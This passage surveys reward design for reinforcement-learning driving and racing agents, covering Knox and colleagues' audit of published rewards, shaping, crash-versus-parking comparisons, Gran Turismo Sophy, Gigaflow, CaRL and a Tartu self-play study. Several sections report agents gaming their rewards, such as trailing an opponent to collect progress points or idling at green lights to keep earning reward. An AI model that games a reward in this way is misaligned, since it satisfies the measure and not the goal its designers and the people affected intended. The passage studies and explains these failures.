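Anyone who thinks ordinary rewards are expressive enough can reply that the state in the following-distance example left out road conditions. If the designer adds friction, slope and brake condition to the state, all roads become parts of one large environment with a single τ. Following at 30 m on snow is then a different state from following at 30 m on a wet road, and an ordinary reward can treat them differently. This reply uses state augmentation again, but adds facts about the world rather than facts about the past.

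The reply seems logically right. Skalse and Abate also make a practical objection, that such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment. This objection is weaker for driving than it sounds, because engineers already know a great deal about tyres and brakes. Their difficulty is finding out which tyre and brake values apply at a given moment.

Koopman and colleagues list many things that can weaken a car's braking, including heat, wear, a splash from a puddle and poor tyre tread. A bend also uses grip that would otherwise slow the car. Braking depends on the surface under each tyre during the stop, so an average for the road isn't enough. In their example, the front car brakes on a strip cleared of snow while the rear car, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

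The road surface can also change while the car is braking. Suppose the rear car that brakes at 6 m/s² and needs a gap of 24 m reaches ice after two seconds of braking. It is still moving at 9.5 m/s and needs another 33 m to stop instead of 7.5 m, so the gap should have been about 49 m. If the ice has a friction coefficient of 0.14 and the road drops 14 m for every 100 m forward, the pull of the slope cancels the braking force, and no gap is long enough. The state would have to include the road ahead as well as the road under the car.

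A designer could instead assume the worst everywhere. Koopman and colleagues calculate that safe gaps at 25 m/s range from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on the combination of braking. They doubt that other road users would put up with a car keeping the gap needed on an icy hill on a warm summer day. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry motorway or hills with patches of ice, and proving a safe gap for the worst case within each set. A separate part of the software estimates which set applies, using evidence such as temperature and recent rain, and can switch to a cautious set before the car reaches a bridge that may have frozen.

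The proof then holds only if the software has picked the right set. Koopman and colleagues agree, and add that separate sets are useful only when the car can tell them apart, which might mean testing its brakes from time to time. A car that is 90 percent sure the road is wet and 10 percent sure it is snowy still has to choose between 24 m and 43 m, so somebody has to decide how sure it must be before it uses the shorter distance.

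Skalse and Abate sketch a way for the agent to learn what is possible, so nobody has to write it down. Alongside its main task, the agent learns how well it could do a side task, such as reaching an unsafe state as fast as possible. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.7, the side task is worth 1 if an unsafe state is one step away, 0.24 at five steps and almost nothing at twenty. The designer subtracts this value from the main reward, so the agent avoids getting close to unsafe states. For a taxi, the side task could be stopping without hitting anything, and the taxi would get a bonus for being able to do it. The bonus would adjust to snow without a new formula, because the taxi would learn the side task on the road it was driving on.

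They have not implemented the method, and it would only partly solve the taxi's problem. The side task measures what the taxi could do while other drivers behave as they did in training. If none of them ever braked hard, the method would treat a two-metre gap as enough to stop safely, and the designer would again have to supply a value for b_f.

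## Nineteen published driving rewards and an attempt to write a better one

Most of the driving rewards discussed so far are invented examples. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked at rewards researchers had actually used. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten of these closely and wrote to the researchers for details the papers left out.

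They then developed eight checks for reward functions, most of which don't require a trained agent. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, and one that fails any of the last four may have one.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| Preference order | A plainly worse trip gets a higher return | 7 of 9 |
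| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The agent learns bad behaviour that the reward pays for | No glaring cases |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something people care about | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same thing | No count |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the agent drove well | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
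| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task | 9 of 10 |

The second and third checks cover only nine of the ten rewards because collisions seem to be impossible in the tenth paper's task.

### Paying for a way of driving

The textbook advice is to reward outcomes, such as arriving and not hitting anyone, and let the agent work out how to achieve them. Thirteen of the 19 reward functions rewarded ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and one penalised the car for having its turn signal on.

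Designers add these terms because they speed up learning. If a half-hour drive earns a reward only at the end, the agent has little evidence about which of its thousands of actions mattered. But a term that helps in one situation can encourage bad driving in another. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 at every step for each metre between the car and the centre of its lane. A car that moves over by a metre for 20 steps to give a cyclist room loses 20, while a car that stays centred and squeezes past loses nothing.

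Knox and colleagues call shaping safe if it comes with a guarantee that it won't harm learning. A common guarantee is that the same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to get this guarantee, using the same idea as in the example of the marathon runner. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

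F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be minus the distance from the centre of the lane, in metres, and leave out discounting. The car loses 1 when it moves over for the cyclist and gets 1 back when it returns, so the manoeuvre costs nothing overall. A beginner that drifts out of its lane still gets an immediate penalty. (The potential must have the same value wherever a trip can end, or the shaping will favour some endings over others.)

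Eight of the 13 shaped rewards were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the reward for outcomes, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Only Jaritz and colleagues, who trained a car for a racing game, discussed the harm shaping caused. Their car didn't take the best line through corners, partly because "the car will always try to remain in the track center".

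It isn't always clear what counts as shaping. One of the 19 rewards encouraged the car to keep to the right when the lane was free, which is a hint about driving in some places and a legal requirement in others, including some US states. A penalty for fuel use reflects a cost people care about, whereas nobody cares about being in the middle of the lane for its own sake. The fuel penalty can still look like a bad hint, since it discourages accelerating even to escape a collision, but if its weight is right, the car will save fuel only when the saving is worth it.

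### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards give the one that crashes a higher return.

The table shows their estimates for four of the rewards. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published their reward with CARLA, a driving simulator that many later studies use. Chen and colleagues trained a car to cross a roundabout, Isele and colleagues trained one to cross junctions with a blocked view, and Cai and colleagues trained one to drive through crowds.

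| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The first two rewards go wrong because they add points for driving at every step but subtract points for a crash only once. The car on the roundabout gains about 5 points for each tenth of a second at its best speed and loses 10 for a collision, so it makes up for a crash in about two tenths of a second. The CARLA reward adds 1 point for every metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as a number from 0 to 1. On that scale, wrecking the car reduces the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

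These estimates depend on assumptions. Knox and colleagues assume a 1 km trip where a paper gives too little information, and they leave out discounting, which they treat as an aid to training rather than part of the task. Discounting wouldn't improve the results for the seven rewards, though, because the positive reward for driving comes before the crash and would therefore shrink less than the crash penalty.

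All nine rewards rank a safe arrival above a crash, so a car that can reliably arrive safely scores higher by doing so. The wrong order matters when training has produced a mediocre driver and somebody has to decide whether to let it drive. Skalse and Abate had this situation in mind when they asked for rewards that rank bad policies correctly.

### How much risk a reward accepts

The third check finds the accident risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. It is the break-even probability from the Continuity axiom, with a crash as the worst outcome, parking as the middle one and arrival as the best.

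Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 for a safe arrival, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash halfway. If p is the probability of arriving safely, the two options tie when

100p − 900(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 0.9, or nine safe arrivals for every crash. The nine arrivals cover 90 km and the trip with the crash covers 5 km, so the indifference point is 95 km per collision. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores higher than staying parked.

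If people will tolerate only one collision per 800,000 km, the car must complete about 80,000 trips for each crash. The crash penalty must cancel the reward from 80,000 arrivals, so it has to be about 8 million. A designer who picks 900 because it looks large next to the arrival reward of 100 has set the penalty too low by a factor of almost 9,000.

Only two of the nine rewards have an indifference point at all. The other seven rate the crash above the parked car, so driving beats parking however often the car crashes. The reward for crossing junctions has an indifference point of 0.11 km per collision. For the reward for driving through crowds, it is 1.02 km, which corresponds to about 25 arrivals per crash on a 40 m trip. (The published calculation prints the return for this crash as −516, which leaves out the car's speed, but the final figure uses the right value.)

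For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often US drivers of different ages have collisions that the police record. They also made a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, by assuming that alcohol makes a crash 37 times as likely. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that. The strictest one would approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. (One of the nine comes from the racing game, where nobody expects real-world safety.)

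Most people would keep driving if the roads became slightly more dangerous, so a driver's crash rate isn't an indifference point. Knox and colleagues therefore use the human figures only as rough bounds. The law lets 16-year-olds drive only when sober, which suggests that society's limit lies between the crash rates of sober and drunk 16-year-olds. A 2,000-fold gap is much too large for this uncertainty to matter.

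### Would a large penalty teach the car not to move?

A realistic crash penalty might teach a learner never to drive, because its first attempts are bad. Suppose it crashes on one trip in ten and the penalty is 8 million. Its expected return is about −800,000 per trip, which it can raise to 0 by never moving. It then gets no more practice, so it never becomes good enough for driving to be worthwhile.

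Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start training with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping to phase the penalty in. A learner that crashes on one trip in ten will keep driving as long as the penalty is below 900. Once it crashes on only one trip in a thousand, it will keep driving with any penalty below 99,900. The right amount of leniency therefore depends on how well the car currently drives. The designer can leave the true reward unchanged and raise the training penalty as the car improves, so that the penalty reaches its true value before training ends.

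This seems right about what the reward should be, but Knox and colleagues didn't test it and leave a demonstration to future work. Even a correct reward can be hard to learn from. A car that starts with a good policy and meets the standard of one collision per 800,000 km would drive for about 13,000 hours at 60 km/h between crashes, so it would get very little evidence about whether a change to its driving had made it safer.

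### Tuning the reward until the car drives well

The eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards all used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

Tuning a reward this way can produce an agent that drives well in the tests, but the designers' real standard is then whatever they used to judge the driving, and the reward is only a means of meeting it. The reward may work for only one learning algorithm and one length of training. Designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, which gives it more time to find behaviour that earns reward but that the designers never saw. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm the designers used while tuning it.

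Trial and error may explain why the fourth check found no obvious loopholes. A designer can easily spot a car that drives in circles to collect reward for progress, and will change the reward. A penalty that is 9,000 times too small is harder to notice, especially if the agent has never had to choose between crashing and staying parked.

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of tuning. Designers may tune a shaping reward kept separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward if they learn something about what they want by watching the car. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of ordinary trial-and-error tuning. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) cites a later paper on the subject by Booth, Knox and colleagues, whose title includes the phrase "misdesign through overfitting and invalid task specifications".

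### A reward from April 2026

The 19 papers appeared in 2020 or earlier, so it is worth applying the first three checks to a recent reward. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, trained agents in two CARLA towns and tested them in two others. This is a simulator study with clear weather and no other traffic, and its purpose is to compare training methods that all use the same reward. At each step of 0.05 seconds, the reward adds up:

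- 50 times the progress along a reference path, with the progress capped at 0.5 per step;
- 200 for reaching the goal and −500 for each collision;
- penalties for leaving the path or lane, pointing the wrong way, sliding sideways, and driving faster or slower than 5 m/s;
- −2 while the car moves at less than 1 km/h, changing to −50 after ten seconds, when the run ends.

Most of these terms reward a way of driving. Nobody wants a car to travel at exactly 18 km/h for its own sake. Khanzada and Kwon describe the low-speed penalty as shaping, but they don't separate a true reward from the shaping terms or guarantee that those terms are safe. The reward therefore fails the first check.

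Khanzada and Kwon don't calculate returns for a crash or a parked car. The calculation below is new. It uses Knox and colleagues' method and assumes a 110 m route, the average distance per run in one of the test towns. It also assumes that the car drives at a steady 5 m/s in perfect position and has at most one collision, and it doesn't discount later rewards. Khanzada and Kwon don't say whether they measure progress in metres or as a fraction of the route, so the table gives both. Metres seem more likely, because at 5 m/s the car covers 0.25 m per step and the cap is 0.5.

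| Trip | Progress in metres | Progress as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 5,700 | 250 |
| Crash halfway | 2,250 | −475 |
| Motionless until the run ends | −1,448 | −1,448 |
| Never sent out | 0 | 0 |

With distance measured in metres, the crash scores higher than both ways of staying parked. With distance measured as a fraction, the crash still scores higher than a motionless car but lower than a car that nobody sends out, and the reward passes the second check only in this last comparison. The indifference point is then 1.9 arrivals per crash, or about 0.26 km per collision, so the reward fails the third check. To move that point to one collision per 800,000 km, the penalty would have to be about 1.8 billion instead of 500.

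The trained agents drove much more safely than this. With the best method, they had no collisions in one test town and about one per 20 km in the other. The roads were empty, and a crash ended the run, so the agent lost any reward it could still have earned. The reward seems to work for comparing training methods on empty roads.

This reward function would be dangerous in traffic. A stationary car loses 7 points per step, or 140 per second. If progress is measured as a fraction of the route, a car that stops halfway for six seconds to let a pedestrian cross, then completes the trip, gets a return of −590, which is worse than the −475 it would get for hitting the pedestrian.

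This kind of reward is not unusual. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), published a month earlier, also adds up rewards for progress and speed, a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane, and a final reward for arriving or penalty for crashing.

### What reviews found in 2024 and 2025

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and reports that none of the first three has a standard definition. The simplest collision penalty is the same for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Many rewards set the target speed at the legal limit, whatever the weather or traffic. Nine of the reviewed papers leave out comfort, and two others penalise hard braking, which a car may need to avoid a crash.

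*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 studies that use the CARLA simulator and lists infrequent rewards and the lack of safety guarantees among the open problems. Two of the three researchers also wrote the April 2026 study, so the faults in that study's reward don't come from ignorance of the field.

The reviews disagree somewhat with Knox and colleagues about how many terms a reward should have. Knox and colleagues warn that omitting an outcome makes the agent indifferent to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many terms make tuning harder, send the learner conflicting signals and obscure the main task. Both can be right, because a designer can remove terms that only hint at how to drive without losing anything people care about,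 but removing an outcome such as comfort changes the goal.

Some researchers now use AI models to write the reward terms. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) assumes that the true reward for driving is hard to obtain, and has a model generate a shaped substitute. A separate "fitness function" scores the resulting trips with a single number. This can save a lot of manual tuning, but somebody still has to decide what makes one trip better than another.

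### Progress, the law and comfort

After the audit, Knox and colleagues tried to write three parts of a better reward themselves, and ran into difficulties with each.

To reward progress, Knox and colleagues first considered the fraction of the route completed, which adds up to 1 over a full trip. But suppose one taxi service always stops halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5 per trip. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, because a cancelled trip leaves them at home instead of stranded halfway.

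A better measure would score each drop-off point by how useful it is to the passenger. If home is worth 0, the destination 10 and the halfway point −5, the service that always stops halfway averages −5 and the one that cancels averages 5. A Markov reward can use these values, since the car's location is part of the state. But the values are hard to find because they depend on the passenger's needs. Being dropped a kilometre from a pharmacy is a nuisance for someone who wants a snack but may be a disaster for someone who urgently needs medicine. The taxi usually lacks this information, although Knox and colleagues suggest letting people say when a trip is especially important.

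To reward obeying the law, they considered subtracting the legal penalties the car would incur from its reward. These penalties include fines, time spent with the police and courts, and perhaps prison, and there is no obvious way to measure them in a common unit. They also leave out the harm to other people. Adding that harm risks counting it twice, once as a broken law and once as a collision. The designer would also need a version of the traffic laws that a computer can use for every region where the car drives.

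Charging only for expected penalties would have another drawback. If a taxi has a 1 percent chance of a $50 fine for blocking a cycle lane, the expected cost is 50 cents. If its reward function sets the value of a minute higher than that, the taxi will block the lane to save a minute. Some passengers might accept this, but cyclists and the town probably would not.

Comfort is hard to define and to measure. Knox and colleagues describe a passenger whose driver brakes later than the passenger would have. The car stops safely, but for a moment the passenger doesn't know whether the driver has seen the danger. A reward based on collisions doesn't capture this fear, and one based on acceleration may not either. Asking passengers to rate every trip would annoy them, and people don't always report their experiences accurately. The company could instead track whether passengers use the service again,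 but they might return because it is cheap.

Official measures of self-driving performance don't fill these gaps. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel between disengagements, which are moments when the software hands over control or a safety driver takes it. Like distance per collision, this covers only progress and one kind of failure. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, because a cautious safety driver who takes over often shortens the distance between disengagements but prevents some collisions.

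Knox and colleagues also say they found no research on how to measure how well a reward matches the interests of everyone it affects. Their eight checks can identify a bad reward, but a reward that passes all of them isn't necessarily good.

### Putting a price on outcomes

A designer who has good measures of progress, legality and comfort still has to combine them. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The utility of a trip would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, including people outside the car. The designer would estimate what people are willing to pay for outcomes that have no market price, and could then add up the amounts without choosing weights.

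Death already has an official price of this kind, the value of a statistical life. If ten million people would each pay $1.42 to avoid a one in ten million risk of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department updates it for changes in prices and real incomes. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) calls for comparable values for injuries, and the department's page *Economic Values Used in Analyses* also covers travel time.

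At these prices, the airport taxi's passenger, who considered a fatal crash as bad as 10 million minutes of delay, was in effect valuing their time at $1.42 a minute, or about $85 an hour. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour would have to consider a death as bad as 710,000 hours of delay, or about 81 years.

The prices don't determine how safe a car must be before it may drive. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $20 more than it costs, leaving aside the risk of death. By the indifference test, the trip is worth making if there is less than one death per 710,000 trips, or 7.1 million km. A car at that limit would have many times the death rate of ordinary US traffic, and a regulator would almost certainly refuse to license it. The test compares the trip with staying at home, but most people would compare the car with a human driver. A reward with correct prices would still favour making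 the car safer wherever that cost less than the harm it prevented.

The value of a statistical life is also a price for small risks spread over many people, and it doesn't account for who bears them. It leaves out the fear of a passenger whose car brakes late, the worry of a parent whose street has become a taxi route, and the harm in breaking a law when nobody gets hurt. A designer could try to price each of these, but some people will object to setting a price at all, as the town did when it capped collisions.

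### Teaching a racing car sportsmanship

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how a well-funded team at Sony AI trained Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. The team had to work with a standard that nobody could write down exactly: racing drivers have to be fast without being unsporting. A little contact between cars is acceptable, but human stewards penalise drivers who cause unfair collisions. The rules are ambiguous, and the stewards consider context, such as how much the contact affected each car.

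The team's reward was a hand-tuned weighted sum. It rewarded progress around the track and penalised leaving the course, hitting walls and, on two of the three tracks, letting the tyres slip. The resulting agent drove fast but competed poorly. It learned to follow a quick opponent and collect its reward for progress instead of risking a collision by overtaking. Wurman and colleagues added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing it, so that the agent couldn't accumulate reward by repeatedly passing a car and dropping back. Potential-based shaping prevents loops in the same way.

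Sportsmanship was harder to specify because the agent could detect from the game's data when two cars touched, but not whether anyone deserved a penalty. The team tried several formulas for assigning blame. As they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents "much too aggressive". For the final races, the team stopped trying to assign blame exactly and penalized the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. They added extra penalties for the kinds of collision that stewards were likely to find unacceptable, such as running into the car in front.

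A simple reward can be better than one that looks closer to the real rule. A race steward would not punish a driver for being hit from behind. But an agent penalized only for collisions that a formula counts as its fault has a reason to seek contact that the formula doesn't count. Penalizing every collision removes that incentive, and it is acceptable that the agent is sometimes penalized for collisions it didn't cause.

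The collision penalty also had to be the right size. On the fastest track, raising it made the agent very timid. The team instead added a narrower penalty there, for hitting an opponent from behind or from the side on a straight, and for most collisions in corners. Without the full set of collision penalties, agents became so aggressive that the test drivers and stewards found them unsporting.

People still had to choose which agent would race after training with this reward. Training produced many versions with slightly different strengths, and the team first filtered them by lap times, collisions and performance in set situations. A human committee then reviewed the scores, plots and videos, and picked the versions that seemed the most competitive and best behaved. After a tournament between these versions, the last few raced against test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final decision.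 The longest race had a crowded and chaotic start, so for the first 2,100 metres the team used a version that started well, then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

Sophy's team lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, and won the rematch that October by 104 to 52. In the last race of the rematch, its cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. The agent drove superbly and behaved roughly acceptably toward other drivers, but the people who chose the agent still supplied part of the standard for acceptable behavior.

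Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, uses Sophy as an example of how much human work goes into a successful reward. He argues that this approach won't scale to agents that need a new reward for every task in the real world, because "we do not program the world". He suggests learning rewards from large collections of human judgements instead. Unlike the designers of a real taxi, Sony's team could run the same race as often as it liked, ask expert drivers what they thought of each version, and discard the bad ones before they hurt anybody.

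## Driving agents trained on short rewards in simulation

Since 2025, researchers have trained agents that drive well in simulated cities, using rewards that fail some of the checks in Knox and colleagues' audit. These agents are the strongest evidence that a short reward function can produce competent driving. By contrast, most of the rewards in that audit ranked crashing above staying parked, and Sony's racing team needed people to judge what its reward left out.

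### Learning among copies of itself

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained driving agents through self-play, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. They used a simulator called Gigaflow. Each simulated world contains up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to lorries, all controlled by one neural network. Each road user has its own destination and up to three waypoints.

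As the network improves, the traffic around it improves too, and it encounters harder situations without anyone having to design them. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed, but after 100 billion, all of them got through reliably.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of under $5 per million km, it costs less than $8,000. The training uses no recordings of human drivers.

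The reward has ten terms:

| Term | Reward | Range of the weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 for each waypoint and for the destination | Fixed |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Red light | −w for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | −w per step for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | Penalty for facing against the lane, tiny bonus for facing along it | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
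| Lane centre | Penalty for distance from a preferred position in the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Reversing | −w per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Moving forward | 0.0025 per second above 2.5 m/s | Fixed |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, except when stationary | Fixed |

At the start of each run, the simulator draws new weights for every agent, and each agent receives its own weights as inputs, along with its observations of the road and traffic. The network therefore learns a range of driving styles. Some agents are cautious, some tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Since no agent can see another's weights, each has to learn to cope with reckless drivers.

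After training, a designer can choose a driving style by setting the reward weights. Lowering the red-light weight, for example, makes the same network more likely to run red lights. This postpones part of the specification, because the designer can compare driving styles before settling on the trade-offs. But the weights only adjust terms already in the reward, so no setting can make the agent follow a rule that has no term.

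### How well the agents drove

For the main safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the weights for cautious driving and put 50 cars in each simulated town. The cars averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, meaning a collision or leaving the road. US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favors the agents because every other driver in the test was a copy with the same cautious weights, and because the team turned off the random disturbances used in training.

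The benchmarks are a harder test because they put the agent among traffic it never trained with. CARLA uses scripted traffic in invented towns, while nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real streets. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Best earlier agent | Gigaflow agent |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 |
| nuPlan, traffic that reacts | 92.2 | 93.8 |
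| Waymax | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

The agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five of them. In the others, either another car did something the agent couldn't avoid, such as swerving into it, or the scene began with the agent already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian. A weakness of the Waymax score is that the agent received the human driver's final position as one of its goals. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can reveal which lane the human chose.

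*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from another system, an agent trained entirely by self-play that ranks first on both the standard nuPlan test and a separate suite of rare, interactive situations.

### The price of a crash

The Gigaflow reward would not satisfy Knox and colleagues, because it includes shaping terms, such as one for lane position, and its collision penalty is small. At the highest weight, the penalty for a collision at 50 km/h is about 4.4, while an agent can earn at most 4 from its destination and three waypoints. Ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, an agent that crashes halfway scores −2.4, one that stays parked scores 0, and one that arrives safely scores 4. This ranks the three outcomes correctly, but an agent that crashes halfway on three trips in five still scores higher on average than one that never leaves.

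The trade-off between collisions and time is just as lenient. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't calculate it, but it follows from their settings. Each training step lasts 0.3 seconds and the discount factor is 0.999, so an agent with rewards worth 3 ahead of it loses 0.01 from a one-second delay. A collision with a penalty of 4.4 is then as bad as 440 such delays, or about seven minutes in total. The airport taxi's passenger, by contrast, equated a fatal crash with 10 million minutes of delay.

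Agents trained on this reward can drive 3 million km without an incident, probably because staying safe takes them almost no extra time. An agent that sees a conflict coming can usually avoid it by slowing slightly, and even a small penalty makes that worthwhile. The penalty for a crash doesn't need to be the right size if the agent rarely has to choose between safety and time.

On a real street, the agent more often has to choose between saving time and reducing the risk of a collision. Suppose a child might run out between parked vans, and slowing down beside them takes five extra seconds and prevents one collision in 10,000 passes. Slowing down loses 0.05 of reward and avoids an expected loss of 0.00044, so the agent earns more by keeping its speed. Gigaflow doesn't explicitly model objects that block the view, so its safety test provides little evidence about this choice.

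Discounting also discourages the agents from waiting at red lights, because it makes delayed rewards worth less. If the rewards ahead are worth 3, waiting ten seconds reduces their value by about 0.1, but waiting two minutes reduces it by about 1, as much as the largest penalty for crossing on red. The team capped red lights at ten seconds during training rather than changing the reward. The agents then waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks. Their network has no memory, so it can't distinguish a light that turned red a minute ago from one that has just changed. At a very long light, the reward as written can favour crossing, and the agent waits only because it never learned to exploit this.

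### Points for finishing the route

Jaeger and colleagues, at the University of Tübingen, wanted a reward that did not add up competing terms. Their agent, CaRL, earns points only for progress along its route:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls below 1 when the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. T is a penalty that equals 1 if the car collides or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise.

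On a route of 1 km, each metre is worth 0.1 points. The speeding factor falls evenly from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it, so a car that is 4 km/h too fast earns half as much. If it also exceeds three of the six comfort limits, its reward is multiplied by a further 0.75, leaving 0.0375 points per metre. Speeding also lowers the reward per second. In a 50 km/h zone, a car doing 51 earns about 11 percent less per second than a car doing 50. In a weighted sum, by contrast, the reward for extra progress can outweigh a penalty.

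Serious violations end the run. These include collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or a stop sign, and straying more than 30 metres from the route. The car's main punishment is losing all the points it could still have earned.

This reward fails the parked-car test because a car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49, while one that never moves gets 0. A crash also loses fewer points the later it happens, and only 1.1 points in the last metre of a 1 km route. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that a beginner doesn't lose points for starting to drive. Their stated aim is for the best policy under the reward to also be the best under the CARLA score. This is the weakest sense of "express", and it doesn't determine how the reward should rank bad drivers.

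### The same rewards with larger mini-batches

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier agent. Roach's reward adds up terms for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules calculate at every step. This reward gives an agent much more guidance early in training, but some agents trained on it learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stopped car collects reward continuously without risking a collision. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green briefly, so an agent can stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red.

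The comparison varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps the learning algorithm averages over for each change to the network. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of driving scores, out of 100, across five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Testing only the smaller size would have suggested that the simple reward was worse. At the larger size, agents trained with Roach's reward stood still on many routes, which scores well for position and direction. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer.

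Each row uses a single reward function, so the differences in score within it come from how the agents learned. A trained agent's score is therefore poor evidence about its reward unless somebody also varies how it learns. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth the learning signal, which makes it harder to escape a policy that is better than similar policies but far from the best. Larger mini-batches also mean fewer updates to the network for the same amount of driving, so too few updates may partly explain the Roach agents' scores.

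Waiting at green lights seems to be mainly a failure of learning, since in many training runs the agents eventually stopped waiting and drove on. But the fully trained agents still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably to make it more likely that they would have to stop at the next red. That looks more like a fault in the reward function, which rewards standing at a light.

CaRL, trained with a mini-batch of 16,384 on 300 million steps of experience, scored 64 on Longest6 v2, a version of the Longest6 routes with much faster traffic. Roach scored 22 there with its original settings, and the best agent trained by imitation scored 62. A hand-written driving program scored 73, helped by advance information about which hazards would appear. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in traffic that reacts to it.

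### A city in Estonia

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu, followed Gigaflow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They hope eventually to put such an agent in a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Their reward has most of Gigaflow's terms, with randomly drawn weights, and gives 0.25 for each waypoint. Their networks are about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The version they studied most closely trained on 57 years of driving, compared with about 9,500 for Gigaflow.

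It scored 23 on the Longest6 routes, much worse than Gigaflow's 92. The study is valuable because the team watched recordings of the failures and sorted them by cause.

Some of the problems were failures of learning. In one kind of deadlock, the agent pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. The agent and the oncoming vehicle both braked in time, and then neither moved. Clearing the road and driving on would have earned more waypoints than standing still, so the reward ranked the two correctly. Sisask and colleagues say their agents rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating, which makes sense for a network that was trained among copies of itself.

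### Driving around a red light

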